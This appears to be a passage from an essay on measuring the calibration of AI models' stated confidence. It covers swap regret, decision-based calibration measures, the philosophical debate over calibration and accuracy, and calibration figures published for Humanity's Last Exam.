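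The model that states 90% and 60% illustrates this. As before, a user with threshold t loses t if she acts on a wrong answer and 1 − t if she ignores a right one. If her threshold is just below 0.9, she acts on the answers at 90%, of which 80% are right, and her average loss is 0.11. If the model had always stated 60%, she would have ignored every answer, and her average loss would have been 0.06. Her regret is therefore 0.05, the largest for any threshold.

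A user with a threshold just below 0.6 has zero regret, because she acts on every answer with either model. But she should ignore the answers given 60% confidence, because only 40% of them are right. Ignoring them would lower her average loss from 0.24 to 0.14. A comparison with the best constant forecast can't detect this mistake, because any constant forecast would lead her to treat the two groups the same way.

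Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu introduced a stricter measure, the Calibration Decision Loss, in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024). It uses swap regret, the amount a user could gain by changing her response to each stated confidence separately. For the user with a threshold just below 0.6, this is the full 0.10. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that swap regret equals the improvement from recalibrating the forecasts. In terms of the earlier split, swap regret is the miscalibration part of the user's own scoring rule, and the Calibration Decision Loss is the largest value of that part across all bounded proper rules. If this loss is low, no user with limited stakes loses much by trusting the stated confidences.

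However, nobody can estimate the Calibration Decision Loss reliably from a test. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, use the example of a calibrated model whose confidences all differ. With hindsight, a user could have treated 41.2% as a sign that the answer was right and 41.3% as a sign that it was wrong. The measured loss is therefore at least 1/9 on a test of any size, although the true loss is zero. They show that every measure has this problem if it limits the swap regret of users who respond to the exact confidence.

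Earlier work on a measure called cutoff calibration error avoids the problem by considering only changes a user could make that never reverse the order of the confidences. Bairaktari and colleagues object that this relies on an assumption about the model's errors that is hard to check. They would rather have the user round each confidence before acting on it, so that many answers share the same number and hindsight no longer makes every outcome look predictable.

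The simplest version rounds confidences to about as many levels as the cube root of the number of answers, so 1,000 answers would need about 10 levels. The swap regret of any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 is then at most twice the ECE of the rounded confidences. But halving the contribution from chance takes eight times as many answers. Bairaktari and colleagues propose a smoother version, the Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, whose error shrinks at nearly the best possible rate as the number of answers grows. Their guarantee holds only for users who round in the specified way, but this restriction seems minor, since few people would act differently on 83.1% and 83.4%.

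Protecting users while also rewarding honesty is harder. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that U-calibration encourages forecasters to exaggerate their uncertainty. They also prove that no measure can do all three of the following when a forecaster sees each outcome before the next forecast: reward honesty, limit every user's regret, and give a low error to someone who says 50% for fair coins. The conflict arises because decisions change abruptly at a threshold, so the measure must change abruptly too.

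The conflict mostly disappears if the true probabilities vary a little at random, so that they seldom fall exactly on a threshold. For this case Qiao and Zhao propose step calibration error. For each probability level, it takes all the forecasts up to that level and finds the difference between their sum and the number of those forecast events that happened. The error is the largest of these differences. In the running example the difference is 10 for answers up to 60% and 15 for answers up to 90%, so the error is 15. When they calculate it on random subsets of the forecasts, as Haghtalab and colleagues did, it limits users' regret and leaves forecasters little to gain from misreporting.

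### Is calibration worth having for its own sake?

On all these measures, calibration is valuable because it is useful for something else. Some philosophers have instead included it in the definition of accuracy. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard test this idea using the toadstools from Ramsey's passage. Bonnie and Clyde have two toadstools in their garden and know that half of them are wholesome. Bonnie has a credence of 0.5 that each one is wholesome, while Clyde has a credence of 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Only the first is actually wholesome.

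Bonnie is perfectly calibrated and has a total Brier loss of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Clyde is not calibrated, but his loss is only 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. (His credences are also slightly incoherent, because they add up to 1.1 and he knows that exactly one toadstool is wholesome. Changing 0.2 to 0.1 would fix that and lower his loss to 0.02.) If accuracy is all that matters, Clyde's credences are much better than Bonnie's, despite being uncalibrated.

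Pettigrew responded in a 2016 book by keeping both intuitions. On his view, a person's accuracy depends partly on how close her credences are to their calibrated counterparts and partly on how close those counterparts are to the truth. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object that this view adds a second value. They note that Levinstein had already argued that Pettigrew must either accept more than one epistemic value or give up the idea that moving closer to the truth always helps. Pettigrew answered that calibration only specifies how to pursue accuracy, but Daoust and Côté-Bouchard think this still leaves him with two values.

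Whether the charge succeeds depends on how we find the calibrated counterparts. ECE groups claims that have the same credence. Each of Clyde's credences is then in its own group, so his counterparts are 1 and 0, which match the truth exactly. The squared distance between his credences and these counterparts is 0.05. Bonnie's credences equal her counterparts, which are a squared distance of 0.50 from the truth. For each person, the distance from credences to counterparts and the distance from counterparts to the truth add up to the ordinary Brier loss, so neither gets extra credit for being calibrated.

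The result changes if we put both toadstools in one group because they are the same kind of thing. Clyde's counterparts are then 0.5 and 0.5. Clyde is 0.25 away from these counterparts, which are 0.50 away from the truth. His total of 0.75 is worse than Bonnie's 0.50. This version does reward calibration at the expense of accuracy, so a veritist can't accept it.

The first version is harmless as a description of the Brier score, but Pettigrew meant it as a reason to choose that score over other strictly proper rules. Someone who prefers the cubic rule can agree that the Brier loss splits neatly and still ask why a measure of accuracy has to split that way. The natural answer is that calibration matters, which is what Daoust and Côté-Bouchard accuse him of assuming. Their criticism of his argument is therefore right, even though the Brier score itself doesn't overvalue calibration.

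Calibration also probably has little value apart from its uses. A model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but most of us would not call this an epistemic achievement. We seem to admire a well-calibrated forecaster for being calibrated while giving different probabilities for different cases.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

A developer who wants honest reports should select prompts and models by a proper scoring rule. If she also needs a separate calibration figure and will select by it, a truthful measure such as the one from Hartline and colleagues is safer than ECE. If she only wants to describe a model she has already chosen, the incentive to misreport matters less, and ECE's main drawbacks are that it depends on how the reports are grouped and that it is noisy.

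Low regret does not guarantee good decisions. With the model that states 90% and 60%, a user with a threshold of 0.7 acts on the better half of the answers, and her average loss is 0.13. With the model that always states 60%, she acts on none of them, and her average loss is 0.18. The second model is calibrated, so its users have no regret at any threshold, yet this user does worse with it. She can use decision-based measures to judge how safe it is to take the stated confidences at face value, but she needs a proper score to judge how useful they are. If she already knows her threshold, she can instead calculate the average loss at that threshold.

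Someone who sees a single answer marked "90%" can't recalibrate the model or average over many questions, so she needs to know how often answers with that number are right. A table can show this by listing, for each stated confidence, the number of answers and the share that were right. It also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, which expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show because it uses absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy.

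### What benchmarks publish

Humanity's Last Exam is one of the few widely reported benchmarks with a published calibration figure. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, describes the benchmark. The final version has 2,500 questions, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's results from 18 February 2026. The last column below uses answer accuracy to calculate the calibration error a model would have if it claimed certainty on every question.

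| | Answer accuracy | Calibration error | Error from always claiming 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 68.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 75.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 94.3% |

These very large errors are consistent with models that state high confidence in almost everything, but they also depend heavily on answer accuracy. A model that always claims certainty will get a lower calibration error by answering more questions correctly, even if it becomes no better at judging its own answers. Gemini's error is much lower than Llama's, but both are about nine-tenths of what each model would get by always claiming certainty. For Opus 4.6 the figure is seven-tenths, so it seems to have expressed more doubt than Gemini, though the published errors of 46% and 50% barely show this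 difference.

The two published numbers also don't show whether the confidences help to identify wrong answers. GPT-5 Pro's results would fit a model that states about 81% every time. They would also fit a model that states 100% on 62% of its answers, of which about half are right, and 49% on the rest, all of which are wrong. Both models have the same accuracy, and in every group the gap between confidence and accuracy is 49 points, so their calibration errors are equal whether one averages the gaps or their squares. But a user of the second model could discard the answers given at 49%, more than a third of the total, without losing a correct one. The Brier loss would differ, at 0.46 for the first model and 0.40 for the second. *ConfidenceBench* publishes Brier losses with answer accuracy, which is why we could compare its models with a constant report.

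Mistakes in the answer key also add to the calibration error. The entry on *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that a July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse suggested around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's team partly replicated this finding and said it would keep revising the questions. If 30% of a key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly at 99% confidence would appear to have a calibration error of 29%.

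Newer models have much higher answer accuracy. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9%. A model with 55.5% accuracy that stated 100% confidence on every question would have a calibration error of 44.5%, lower than any in the February table.
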